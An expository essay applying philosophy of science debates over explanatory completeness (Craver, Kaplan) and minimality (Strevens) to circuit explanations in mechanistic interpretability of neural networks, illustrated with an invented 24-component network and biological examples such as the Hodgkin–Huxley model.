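# How much detail should a mechanistic explanation of a neural network include? Completeness and minimality as norms

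## Circuits and their weak contributors

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of such networks to explain what they do. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Philosophers of science were debating explanations of this form, mostly with examples from biology, well before anyone proposed a circuit for a language model. One of their disputes, over how much detail an explanation should include, applies directly to circuits. Many parts of a network contribute to any given behaviour, a good number of them only slightly, so researchers have to decide how weak a contributor can be and still belong in the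 explanation.

### Components and circuits

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe its layout as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. The stream starts out as a numerical encoding of the input. Each layer then adds two things to it. One is the output of its attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The other is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. The final state of the stream is therefore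 a sum:

final state = encoded input + (attention output + perceptron output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + perceptron output) of the last layer

The attention output of a layer is a sum over its heads. The network computes its scores from the final state by an operation that is linear apart from a rescaling step, so each score is also, to a good approximation, a sum with one term per contributor. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each part contributed. The parts are still not independent, because a head's output depends on its input, which is the sum of all earlier parts' outputs.

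A component is any part that a circuit may include. It can be an attention head, a neuron, a connection between two parts, or a feature. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over many neurons, that corresponds to some concept. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use an equally broad definition that includes any unit or structure that serves a specific function in the system. There is probably no single correct way to divide a network into such units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that different divisions may suit different research aims, as they do in biology.

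The induction circuit is a small and well-understood case. Suppose a text runs A B C A B, and the network should continue with C because C followed B the first time. In a transformer with two layers and no perceptrons, two attention heads do this. The previous-token head, in the first layer, writes at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C records that B preceded it. The induction head, in the second layer, works at the end of the text, where the current token is B. It finds the position that records B as the preceding token, which is the position of C, and raises the score of C. According to Barez and colleagues, the pair suffices for the behaviour in this small model, but the mechanism becomes more complex in larger networks. Weak contributors also become a problem in larger networks.

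### How researchers measure a component's effect

The simplest experiment is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and observing the effect on behaviour. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner trace ablation to early neural network research, when experimenters disabled units at random, and compare it with lesions and gene knockouts in biology.

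An experimenter first needs a number that stands for the behaviour. Take the sentence "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the keys to", which ought to continue with "Anna". A convenient number is the margin, the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Paul". If the margin is positive, the network prefers the right answer. The experimenter runs the network once intact and once with some set of components K altered, and takes the difference:

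effect of K = margin of the intact network − margin with K altered

A positive effect means that K promoted the right answer. A negative effect means that K suppressed it, and such a component is called a suppressor.

An experimenter can alter a component by setting its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, such as the same sentence with "Anna handed the keys to" at the end. Swapping in values like this is usually called activation patching, and path patching does the same for a single connection. A head that writes the same thing on every input may show a large effect when the experimenter sets its output to zero, but will show none when the experimenter substitutes its average, because the average is the same as its normal output. An effect size therefore depends on both the component and the replacement value, so two laboratories can report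 different sizes for the same head without either having made a mistake.

The reverse experiment tests a whole circuit. The experimenter leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it, then checks how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit running alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network, and its simplest measure is a ratio:

faithfulness = margin with the circuit alone ÷ margin of the whole network

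Barez and colleagues call this ratio "sufficiency" and report that researchers often reserve "faithful" for circuits whose removal also destroys the behaviour. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They give no source for that range, so it is better to take it as an experienced guess than as a measurement. It is easier to accept their qualitative point that components outside a circuit may still matter, for example in unusual cases, even when the circuit captures the main mechanism.

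### Mechanisms and constitutive relevance

Williams and colleagues hold that mechanistic interpretability is looking for what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, and Kästner and Crook urge AI researchers to borrow the discovery strategies of the life sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The phenomenon to be explained is called the explanandum.

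Craver, Glennan and Povich give a standard illustration in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons turn the contact into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and motor neurons drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. Many other parts of the worm play no role in this. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts that belong to the mechanism, and it distinguishes those parts from the rest. Craver and colleagues insist that the relation makes sense only relative to something the system does. The mechanism here is a mechanism of backing up, not of the worm as such. By the same reasoning, a network has no circuit until somebody has specified a behaviour.

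In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether a known part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. The test combines two experiments. In the bottom-up experiment, the researcher changes the part and looks for a change in the behaviour of the whole. In the top-down experiment, the researcher changes the behaviour of the whole and looks for a change in the part. For the worm, this means silencing a touch neuron to see whether the animal still reverses, and touching the animal to see whether the neuron fires. In a neural network, ablation and patching are bottom-up experiments. For the top-down experiment, the researcher gives the network inputs that do and do not call for the behaviour and records whether the component's activity differs between them.

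Craver counts the part as relevant if both experiments succeed and as irrelevant if both fail. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes the passage on irrelevance from Craver's book. His rule does not cover parts that pass only one experiment, and in practice he treated such cases more strictly than the rule required. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise does not stop them from performing it. Craver excludes the blood flow from the mechanism for that reason alone. Baumgartner and Casini take this as a sign that he needed the test to mark where a mechanism ends, as well as to confirm its members.

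A serious objection to the test is that a researcher cannot change the behaviour of a whole without changing some of its parts, so the top-down experiment is never the clean intervention on one thing that Craver's theory required. In 2021 Craver and colleagues conceded part of this and revised the account. They now treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and a relevant part as one that lies causally between the two. This version suits neural networks rather well, since the prompt is an obvious input, the score is an obvious output, and every component lies between them. It also requires the activity that the researcher produces or blocks in the part to be of the same kind as the activity that occurs when the whole system runs normally, and in an overlapping range. By that standard, patching in a value from a real input looks safer than setting the value to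 zero, which a given head may never come near.

The revised test has no rule for excluding parts, and Baumgartner and Casini have a point here. A part that fails the test may still be relevant. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of the kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one changes nothing, yet both belong to the mechanism.

### Relevance comes in every size

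Neither version of the test sets a minimum effect size. In Craver and colleagues' wording of the original test, "some change" to the part that changes the whole is enough. This may do little harm for a worm neuron, if silencing it either stops the reversal or doesn't. In neural networks, by contrast, performance tends to fall gradually as an experimenter disables more units, an early finding, called graceful degradation, that Millière and Buckner recall. They also cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads in language models "without much observable effect". That wording allows for small effects, which are to be expected because a network computes with finely graded numbers. Removing almost any component that feeds into the output will shift a margin slightly, even if only in the third decimal place.

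A component is weakly relevant if removing it changes the behaviour only slightly. On a literal reading of mutual manipulability, such a component belongs to the mechanism as much as the strongest head in the network does, provided its activity also responds to the task. Circuit researchers therefore need a separate criterion for how large an effect must be. One measure in the survey by Barez and colleagues is the share of inputs on which a set of components has a meaningful effect, defined as one of at least a minimum size τ, but they don't specify a value for τ.

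An invented network with 24 components illustrates the problem. On the sentence about the keys, its margin for "Anna" is 3.3, which is the sum of the components' contributions. Three components, A, B and C, supply most of it, twenty weak components add 0.01 each, and a suppressor, S, subtracts 0.4.

| Component | Contribution to the margin | Margin after removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1.3 |
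| B | +1.0 | 2.3 |
| C | +0.5 | 2.8 |
| Each of the 20 weak components | +0.01 | 3.29 |
| S | −0.4 | 3.7 |

The example assumes that removing a contribution means setting it to zero and that the other contributions stay the same. Real networks often violate the second assumption. Only the last step of the example is a sum, and the components behind each contribution may interact to any degree, as the two heads of the induction circuit do. This answers a possible philosophical objection that the example describes an aggregate rather than a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the two, describing an aggregate's properties as simply the added-up properties of its parts.

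Suppose also that every component is active on sentences of this type and quiet on others. Then all 24 pass both of Craver's experiments. S passes as well, since the test requires only a change, in either direction. The twenty weak components together account for 0.2, about 6% of the margin, and each alone for about 0.3%. If the researcher had drawn the units more coarsely and counted the twenty as one block with an effect of 0.2, nobody would be tempted to dismiss its members one at a time as negligible.

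Faithfulness does not pick out a circuit either. A, B and C alone give a margin of 3.5, which is 106% of the whole network's 3.3, because they leave out S, which lowers the margin. Adding S brings the figure to 94%. Only the full set of components is guaranteed to give exactly 100%, but a list of every component is not what people hope to get from an explanation.

Philosophers have defended two norms that bear on which of the 24 an explanation should name. Explanatory completeness requires an explanation to include everything relevant to what it explains. David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold this norm alongside their 3M requirement, which says that the variables and dependencies in an explanatory model must correspond to parts and causal relations of the mechanism. Explanatory minimality requires an explanation to include only what is needed to account for the thing being explained. Michael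 Strevens holds a version of this norm that keeps only difference-makers, the factors that an explanation cannot drop and still account for what it explains. Circuit researchers also use the words "completeness" and "minimality", but for formal tests that they run on a circuit, and scoring well on those tests is different from satisfying either norm.

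## The completeness norm of Kaplan and Craver

### What the 3M requirement excludes

Kaplan and Craver argued about when a model explains a phenomenon before they argued about how much detail an explanation should include. A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. Craver (2006) points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that a rooster's daily rhythm reliably predicts sunrise but doesn't explain it. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits but doesn't explain why hydrogen emits them. A machine made of Tinkertoy parts can play competent tic-tac-toe, but nobody believes that its gears show how people play.

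To separate explanatory models from cases like these, Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed the 3M requirement. It has two clauses, which Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote in full:

- Clause (a): the model's variables correspond to identifiable parts of the mechanism, to what those parts do, or to how they are organised.
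- Clause (b): the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

Kaplan and Craver examine the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, an equation for how a person's two moving fingers fall into step as they speed up. The equation fits the movements well, but its variables describe only the movements and don't stand for anything in the brain or the muscles. By the 3M standard, the model therefore describes the phenomenon without explaining it.

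3M requires every variable in a model to correspond to something in the mechanism, but it allows the model to leave parts of the mechanism out. The two-head account of the induction circuit passes, since both heads exist and the first feeds the second. A model of the 24-component network with a single variable, for component A, would also pass, although it omits 23 components that contribute to the margin. Even so, critics find 3M too strict. Chirimuuta, in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, and Lauren Ross have both offered counterexamples from neuroscience. The demand that an explanation include everything relevant comes from other parts of Craver's work, especially his treatment of one famous model.

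### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

A neuron signals by means of action potentials, brief spikes in the voltage across its membrane. At rest the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside. During a spike the voltage shoots up to about +35 mV, drops below its resting value and then recovers. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current that crosses the membrane of the squid's giant axon while this happens:

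I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

I is the total current, V is the difference between the voltage and its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and all other ions. Each is a maximum conductance G multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that kind of ion has no net flow. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape of the spike, its threshold, its speed along the axon, the period after a spike when the neuron is hard to excite, and several other features. They won a Nobel Prize for this work.

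Craver nevertheless denies that the equations explain the action potential, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the variables n, m and h to fit their measurements. They could have described the sodium current with one variable, but found the curves easier to fit with two. They did tentatively have a mechanism in mind, in which sodium can pass only when three "activation" particles are in place and one "inactivation" particle is absent. In that mechanism, m³h is the probability that all four conditions are met. If each activation particle is in place with probability 0.5 and the inactivation particle is absent with probability 0.8, then m³h = 0.5³ × 0.8 = 0.1, and a tenth of the maximum conductance is available. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was no evidence for the particles, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally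 well. Craver accepts this and compares the variables to Ptolemy's epicycles, which reproduce the paths of the planets without showing what moves them.

Craver gives more credit to what Hodgkin and Huxley knew besides the equations, namely that the membrane's permeability changes during a spike and that ions then flow across it. He calls this background knowledge a mechanism sketch, an incomplete model that identifies some of the parts and activities and leaves gaps. Some gaps are marked in a diagram by black boxes or question marks. Others are concealed by what he calls filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that stand in for an activity nobody has yet described. "Channel" was once a filler term. The neurophysiologist Bertil Hille recalled that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists would stand up at meetings and ask anyone who used the word to declare that it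 had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins, sequenced them and learned a good deal about how they open and close. According to Craver, scientists had only modeled the action potential until these discoveries allowed them to explain it.

He calls the opposite extreme from a sketch an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. For the action potential, this means covering its normal course, its failure when the poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium channels, its variation with the diameter of the neuron, and its behaviour under laboratory conditions that never occur in a living squid. It also means covering by-products such as the gating charge, a slight movement of charge that accompanies the opening of a sodium channel and apparently does nothing for the neuron. The more broadly a researcher defines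 the phenomenon, the more parts become relevant to it. By the same standard, an account of how a language model completes the sentence about the keys would have to cover the margin under ablation as well as in normal use, so a component that does almost nothing in the intact network could become important.

Arnon Levy gave a contrary reading of the same model in 2014, arguing that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular details on purpose. The current through a patch of membrane depends on how many of its channels are open, not on which ones. The model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events, and describing each event would add nothing to that explanation.

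Levy and Craver are partly answering different questions. One is why the voltage rises and falls. The equations explain much of this when read as claims about ionic currents, and Craver himself allows that with such an interpretation they "carry considerable explanatory weight". The other question is why the sodium conductance rises when it does, and here the equations give only a fitted curve. When Hodgkin and Huxley disclaim "anything more than an empirical description", they are discussing the time-course of the permeability changes, which belongs to the second question. The disclaimer doesn't show that they thought the spike itself was still unexplained, so Levy's reading fits the historical evidence better than Craver's presentation suggests.

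Craver himself allows that such equations can explain some things and not others. On his account, Snell's law, which relates the angle of a light beam in glass to its angle in water, explains why a given beam bends by a given amount, but not why light bends at all. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver later distinguished several senses of "phenomenological law" and argued that, on a mechanistic theory, some such laws are explanatory and others are not.

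### Explanations as things in the world

In a second 2011 paper, Kaplan went further than 3M and wrote that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model of a system explains its behaviour better. This claim is easier to understand given the distinction that Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023) draw between two conceptions of explanation in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*. On the ontic conception, which Craver has defended, the mechanism itself explains. The ions and the membrane explain the spike because they constitute it, and they would explain it even if nobody had ever studied them. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is a description, and people's interests and goals help determine which true descriptions of a mechanism count as explanations. Krickel and colleagues regard the two conceptions as compatible because "explain"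 has both senses.

On the ontic conception, the mechanism itself is the explanation, so omitting relevant parts can hardly improve it. A relevant part belongs to the explanation whether or not anyone mentions it, and a model that leaves it out conveys less of the explanation. On this view, the twenty weak components of the invented network are part of the explanation of its margin, and a researcher who drops them from a diagram does so for the reader's convenience.

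Craver had made room for such conveniences in 2006 by distinguishing ideal from pragmatic completeness. A model is pragmatically complete when it meets the demands of the situation in which someone asked for an explanation. The situation determines what the person wants explained and how much detail is enough. Once that is settled, however, whether a given fact is relevant is an objective matter. He also thought that an ideally complete description would be useless to human beings, who cannot keep track of that many factors at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report that Craver appeals to these passages to deny that he ever held "more details the better". The denial is fair as far as practice goes, but it does less to answer critics who think that a shorter explanation can be better as an explanation, because his reasons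 for omitting relevant details are pragmatic.

Craver has a stronger reply in a sentence that Baumgartner and Casini quote from *Explaining the Brain*. He wrote that good explanations of the relevant kind describe "all and only" the components and other features relevant to the phenomenon. The word "only" already excludes many details. For example, neither the colour of the laboratory walls nor the exact position of every water molecule in the axon is likely to be relevant to the shape of the spike.

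Showing that an explanation meets the norm is a separate problem. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, complains that mechanists ask for all the relevant features without saying how anyone could show that they have them all. He proposes using simulations, which let researchers infer that the known parameters suffice for the phenomenon. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily than biologists because they can run a circuit alone. But such a run can show only that the circuit is sufficient. In the invented network, A, B and C suffice for the margin, but a circuit made up of those three still omits 21 relevant components.

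### More relevant details

By 2020 several philosophers had accused mechanists of holding that a model is complete only if it describes everything about a mechanism, and that any added detail therefore improves an incomplete model. Craver and Kaplan replied that they held neither view. They defended the weaker thesis that a model that includes more of the relevant details than another has more explanatory force, other things being equal. On this view, irrelevant details add no explanatory force.

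The completeness norm then depends on what counts as relevant. Craver and Kaplan tie relevance to a contrast, so a detail can be relevant to one question about an event and irrelevant to another. As Krickel and colleagues restate the idea, a request for explanation has the form "Why does this variable have the value p rather than q?" The answer describes how the mechanism behind the actual outcome differs from the mechanism that would have produced the other one. If somebody asks why a roundworm backed up when touched rather than staying where it was, the answer should include the touch-sensitive neurons. If the question is why the worm backed up quickly rather than slowly, the condition of its muscles may matter more, and the touch neurons may be irrelevant because they would have fired in either case.

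Craver and Kaplan also use the term "Salmon-completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that to explain something is to fit it into the causal patterns of the world. An explanation is Salmon-complete if it contains every factor relevant to the contrast being explained. They deny that a model must be Salmon-complete to explain anything. A model with some of the relevant factors explains to some degree, and adding more of them increases that degree.

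Kaplan and Craver accept that abstract models have advantages. A model with fewer variables is easier to learn, faster to compute and often applicable to more systems. But in their view, these advantages do not make it a better explanation. Defenders of minimality disagree, because they think that removing relevant causes from an explanation can improve it as an explanation.

The original accusation does not apply to the revised norm, but the norm is still demanding because, like mutual manipulability, it sets no minimum effect size. Once a researcher has fixed a contrast, including any component that makes a difference to it improves the explanation. The researcher can leave out a weak component only by choosing a contrast to which it makes no difference.

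### Kohár and Krickel's repair

In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel welcomed the appeal to contrasts but argued, for three reasons, that Craver and Kaplan were wrong to treat the contrast as the phenomenon itself.

The Odd Ontology Problem concerns what kind of thing a contrast is. A mechanism's parts are parts of something that happens, such as a neuron firing. "Peaking at 30 mV rather than higher" is not a further event in the neuron, so it is hard to see how an ion channel could be part of it.

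The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem arises if each contrast has its own mechanism. When a neuron fires once, its voltage peaks at 30 mV rather than 31, at 30 rather than 50, and after one millisecond rather than two. The neuron would then contain a separate mechanism for every such contrast one could draw.

The Ontic Completeness Problem concerns the tension between a norm of completeness and a purely ontic view of explanation. On that view, the explanation is the mechanism itself, so it cannot have anything missing. Only a description of the mechanism can be more or less complete.

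Their repair assigns the mechanism to the plain phenomenon and uses the contrast afterwards, to select from the mechanism what belongs in the explanation. Krickel and colleagues set out the procedure for a neuron whose action potential always peaks at 30 mV rather than at some higher value:

1. Find all the parts, activities and organisation that constitute the neuron's actual action potential.
2. Find the mechanisms that would constitute action potentials with a peak above 30 mV.
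3. Among these, find the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the actual mechanism and this closest alternative, and keep only those that all the mechanisms from step 2 share.

To measure similarity in step 3, Kohár and Krickel draw on edit distance, which in computer science is the number of elementary changes needed to turn one string of letters into another. The distance between two mechanisms is zero only when they have the same constituents. The restriction in step 4 is needed because a peak above 30 mV could be 31, 50 or 70 mV. A feature that distinguishes the actual neuron from one that peaks at 35 mV may not distinguish it from neurons with other peaks above 30 mV, and the question was about higher peaks in general. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure a regulative ideal and admit that actual research is much messier.

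The repair weakens the ontic view. Under the procedure, a component must still be part of the mechanism to be included in the explanation, but that is no longer sufficient. The explanation must also be more than accurate. It has to be specific enough to distinguish the actual mechanism from all the alternatives, and general enough to cover what the alternatives have in common.

Kohár and Krickel also address what they call the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection. An ion channel has parts, those parts have parts, and so on. If further relevant detail always improves an explanation, the norm seems to favour taking every explanation down to fundamental physics. Kohár and Krickel agree that this would be absurd. The activity of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is clearly relevant to how an animal remembers places, while the interactions of quarks clearly are not, so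 details must stop being relevant at some level in between.

Under Krickel and colleagues' procedure, an explanation includes a lower-level detail only if that detail distinguishes the actual mechanism from every mechanism that would produce the contrasting outcome. Their example is the question why an action potential spreads from one population of neurons to another rather than failing to spread. The possible mechanisms vary in the number of neurons, the size of the cell bodies, the length of the axons and much else. According to one hypothesis, the action potential spreads only if the two populations are synchronised, so that the receiving neurons are excitable when the sending neurons fire. "Because the neurons are synchronised rather than not" would then be a complete answer, and adding the lengths of the axons would not improve it. The procedure does not favour high-level answers as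 such, since a molecule would belong in the explanation if every alternative differed from the actual mechanism in that molecule.

Such an answer can be very different from a list of parts, as a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and co-workers shows. As Krickel and colleagues report it, Yu's team modelled each person's brain as a network of 90 regions, with connections in five frequency bands of brain activity. The hubs, which are the best-connected regions in healthy people, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients with weaker hubs had poorer cognitive scores. The proposed explanation of why some patients have cognitive deficits and others don't is greater damage to the hubs. Listing each patient's connections wouldn't improve this explanation, because patients with deficits differ in their connections but share the damaged hubs. On this view, "hub" isn't a filler term to be replaced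 with biological detail. The study shows what form a complete but abstract mechanistic explanation could take, although its data were correlational, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge, and so don't establish that hub damage causes the deficits.

It is unclear how well this account fits 3M. Clause (a) requires variables to correspond to features of the mechanism, but many different arrangements of connections can amount to the same degree of hub damage. Krickel and colleagues recognise this tension and offer their account only as a starting point for a more general theory of how abstract terms map onto mechanisms.

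### Mechanists who welcome abstraction

Other mechanists had already given abstraction a larger role than Craver and Kaplan do. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that a mechanism's organisation is often easiest to understand if we ignore what its parts are made of. Their example was the network motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs in many biological networks. Biologists can work out how a motif will behave from the pattern alone, using tools such as graph theory. Levy and Bechtel consider this abstract reasoning part of the explanation, not just a convenient summary of it.

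Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves abstraction. Scientists rarely want to explain one spike in one squid. They usually want to explain a type of spike that many slightly different cells produce, so the explanation has to leave out whatever varies from cell to cell. This would be true even if human memory were unlimited. The same holds for circuits, which researchers usually propose for a whole class of sentences.

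Cao and Yamins bring the argument to artificial neural networks, which they defend as mechanistic models of the brain's visual system. They begin from an abstraction that experimenters already use. To a reasonable approximation, a neuron in the visual system adds up its inputs with different weights and passes the sum through a simple function:

output of neuron i = N(sum of a_ij × output of neuron j, over all inputs j, + b)

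Here a_ij is the weight of the connection from j to i, b is a constant, and N is a function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Artificial neurons work the same way. Cao and Yamins call the formula provisional and would replace it if physiologists found a better one.

They then extend 3M into 3M++. A model must be "runnable", meaning that it retains enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon when run. Its parts must also map onto a brain by the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. No two brains match neuron for neuron, so it would be unreasonable to hold a model to a stricter standard. The mapping is easier for a circuit, which is already a piece of the network it explains, and the runnability requirement applies directly. Runnability sets a minimum level of detail but no maximum. A separate condition, that an explanatory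 model be intelligible, is the reason to include less.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes what remains of the mechanistic ideal even more loosely, saying that people explain a thing by identifying its causes and the organised capacities of its parts. This description doesn't specify how many of the parts an explanation should mention.

### Two contrasts in the 24-component network

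The revised norm can give a definite answer for the invented network if we assume that the only alternative mechanisms are versions of this network with some components switched off. In the full network, A adds 2.0 to the margin, B adds 1.0, C adds 0.5, twenty weak components add 0.01 each, and S subtracts 0.4.

The first contrast is between a margin of at least 2 and a lower one. Switching off A alone lowers the margin to 1.3. Switching off any other single component leaves it at 2 or above, so a researcher who tested components one at a time would conclude that only A is relevant. But switching off B and C together lowers the margin to 1.8. In a full search, the margin falls below 2 exactly when A is off, or when B and C are both off while S is on. In every version of the network, switching any number of the twenty weak components on or off leaves the margin on the same side of 2.

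But the weak components alone explain why the margin is 3.3 rather than 3.1. Switching off all twenty lowers it to exactly 3.1. A, B, C and S are the same in the intact network and in that version, so they are not part of this explanation, even though A contributes more to the margin than any other component.

Kohár and Krickel's procedure complicates this result, because switching off C, S and any ten of the weak components also gives a margin of 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 3.1. This takes twelve changes instead of twenty, so it is the closer alternative, and there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten. All of these versions have at least ten of the twenty weak components off, but no particular weak component is off in every version.

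| Contrast | Versions with the other outcome | What all of them share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 rather than less | A off, or B and C off with S on | A, B, C and S together supply at most 1.6, instead of 3.1 |
| 3.3 rather than 3.1 | All twenty weak components off, or C, S and ten weak components off | The weak components together supply at most 0.1, instead of 0.2 |

In both cases the shared difference is a fact about a group. The second explanation includes the weak components only as a total. The complete explanation also depends on the choice of units. If the researcher had counted the twenty as one block, only the version without the block would have a margin of 3.1, and the block would be the complete explanation.

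The procedure must also limit which descriptions of a group are acceptable. For example, "All 24 components together supply less than 2" merely restates the outcome, though it is true of every version on the other side of the first contrast. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects more broadly that too many models satisfy the mechanists' core conditions.

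The answers depend on the assumption that components are either on or off. If A could supply 1.8 instead of 2.0, that change alone would also bring the margin to 3.1, with every weak component still in place. The weak components would then no longer be part of what all the alternatives share. Krickel and colleagues refer to "all possible mechanisms" behind the contrasting outcome, but when every number in a network can vary continuously, someone has to decide which possibilities count.

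## Strevens's norm: keep only what makes a difference

In *Depth* (2011), a summary of his 2008 book of the same name, Michael Strevens argues that a good explanation leaves out details that affect how an event happens but make no difference to whether it happens. When a brick breaks a window, the brick's speed and mass, fine scratches in the pane and the temperature of the room all change the pattern of cracks at least slightly, but most such factors make no difference to whether the window breaks. Strevens calls his theory the kairetic account, after *kairos*, a Greek word for a decisive point.

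Like Craver, Strevens thinks of an explanation as a set of facts in the world rather than an act of communication. Craver omits relevant factors for pragmatic reasons, but Strevens's reason for leaving things out has nothing to do with human limits. He considers an account of the breaking window complete without the scratches.

### From causal influences to a kernel

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Strevens's account as having two factors. One is causal influence, the relation by which one event affects another in fundamental physics. Strevens doesn't commit to a theory of this relation, because he thinks several would serve his purposes. The other is a test that selects which of the influences on an event made a difference to whether it occurred.

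The test applies to causal models. Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* gives a simplified restatement in which a causal model is an argument whose premises are all true and entail that the event occurred. It usually has three kinds of premise: the initial conditions, a law that links them to the result, and a condition that nothing interfered. For the window, these would be the brick's mass and speed, a law about when glass of this kind breaks, and the absence of anything in the brick's way.

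The derivation must also follow the direction of causation. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Strevens says that the premises causally entail the event when the derivation runs from causes to effect in the way the actual process did.

A researcher then strips the model down:

1. Remove every premise that the causal entailment doesn't need. The colour of the brick is an obvious candidate.
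2. Replace each remaining premise with the weakest one that still does its job. Bhogal, in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*, gives the example of an object with a mass of 10 g moving at 2 m/s. Its momentum is 20 g·m/s. If any momentum above 15 would have produced the event, "the momentum was over 15 g·m/s" can replace both exact figures.

The eliminative procedure removes whole premises. Strevens's fuller version, the optimizing procedure, also weakens premises, and this weakening needs a limit. Weatherson shows why with the case of Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. "Sam ate raw eggs bought at midday" is too detailed, because the time of purchase doesn't matter. "Sam ate raw eggs" is a better explanation, but it can be weakened further to "Sam either ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka", which is true and also entails the result. If weaker premises were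 always better, this last statement would be the best explanation of the three, even though it gives too little information.

Strevens therefore balances three properties of a model. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews collects his definitions:

- Generality is the breadth of the range of possible systems of which the model would be true.
- Cohesion requires the different processes that could make the model true to be causally contiguous, meaning that they form a connected set by the standards of fundamental physics. Throws of a brick at speeds between 5 and 30 mph are contiguous, since each shades into the next. Poisoning by eggs and poisoning by vodka are not.
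- Accuracy is the closeness of what the model entails to the event that actually occurred.

The model with the best combination of the three is an explanatory kernel. An event can have several kernels because a researcher can start from different causal models. Strevens counts each kernel as a complete explanation, and a factor is a difference-maker if it appears in at least one of them.

### Black boxes and deliberate falsehoods

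According to Potochnik's *Explanation and Understanding*, Strevens lets people decide how far back in time to trace an event's causes, but he requires them to show how any high-level law in the explanation results from lower-level processes, ultimately those of physics. So he wants few premises at any one level, but he also wants the explanation to cover every level down to physics.

Hardly any working scientist does this, and Strevens accommodates them with frameworks. A framework is a set of facts that an explanation takes for granted. Suppose somebody swallowed poison, took an antidote and survived. The poison didn't help cause the survival, and an antidote normally makes no difference to whether someone survives. But if we ask why the person survived given the poisoning, the poisoning belongs to the framework and the antidote becomes a difference-maker. A framework can also contain black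 boxes, parts of a system that the explanation describes only by what they do. Strevens accepts explanations that rely on a framework but ranks them below standalone ones, which take nothing for granted. By his standard, nearly every circuit explanation depends on a framework, since researchers take the chips that run the network for granted and may also black-box how a head computes its output.

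Strevens also has to account for explanations that contain falsehoods. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide, although real molecules collide all the time. According to Strevens, this idealization does no harm because collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys the law. Readers can even learn from it that collisions don't matter here.

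Weatherson applies the idea to four competing petrol stations on one corner that all charge the same price. Economists explain this partly by assuming that customers can learn every price at no cost. Following Strevens, Weatherson charitably reads this assumption as the claim that the cost lies in a small range that includes zero. The size of the range depends on the question, and it must be narrower when somebody asks why stations put up such large price signs. A circuit diagram that leaves out the weak components could similarly be read to mean that their total contribution is too small to matter to the behaviour in question, which may be true even though the contribution isn't zero.

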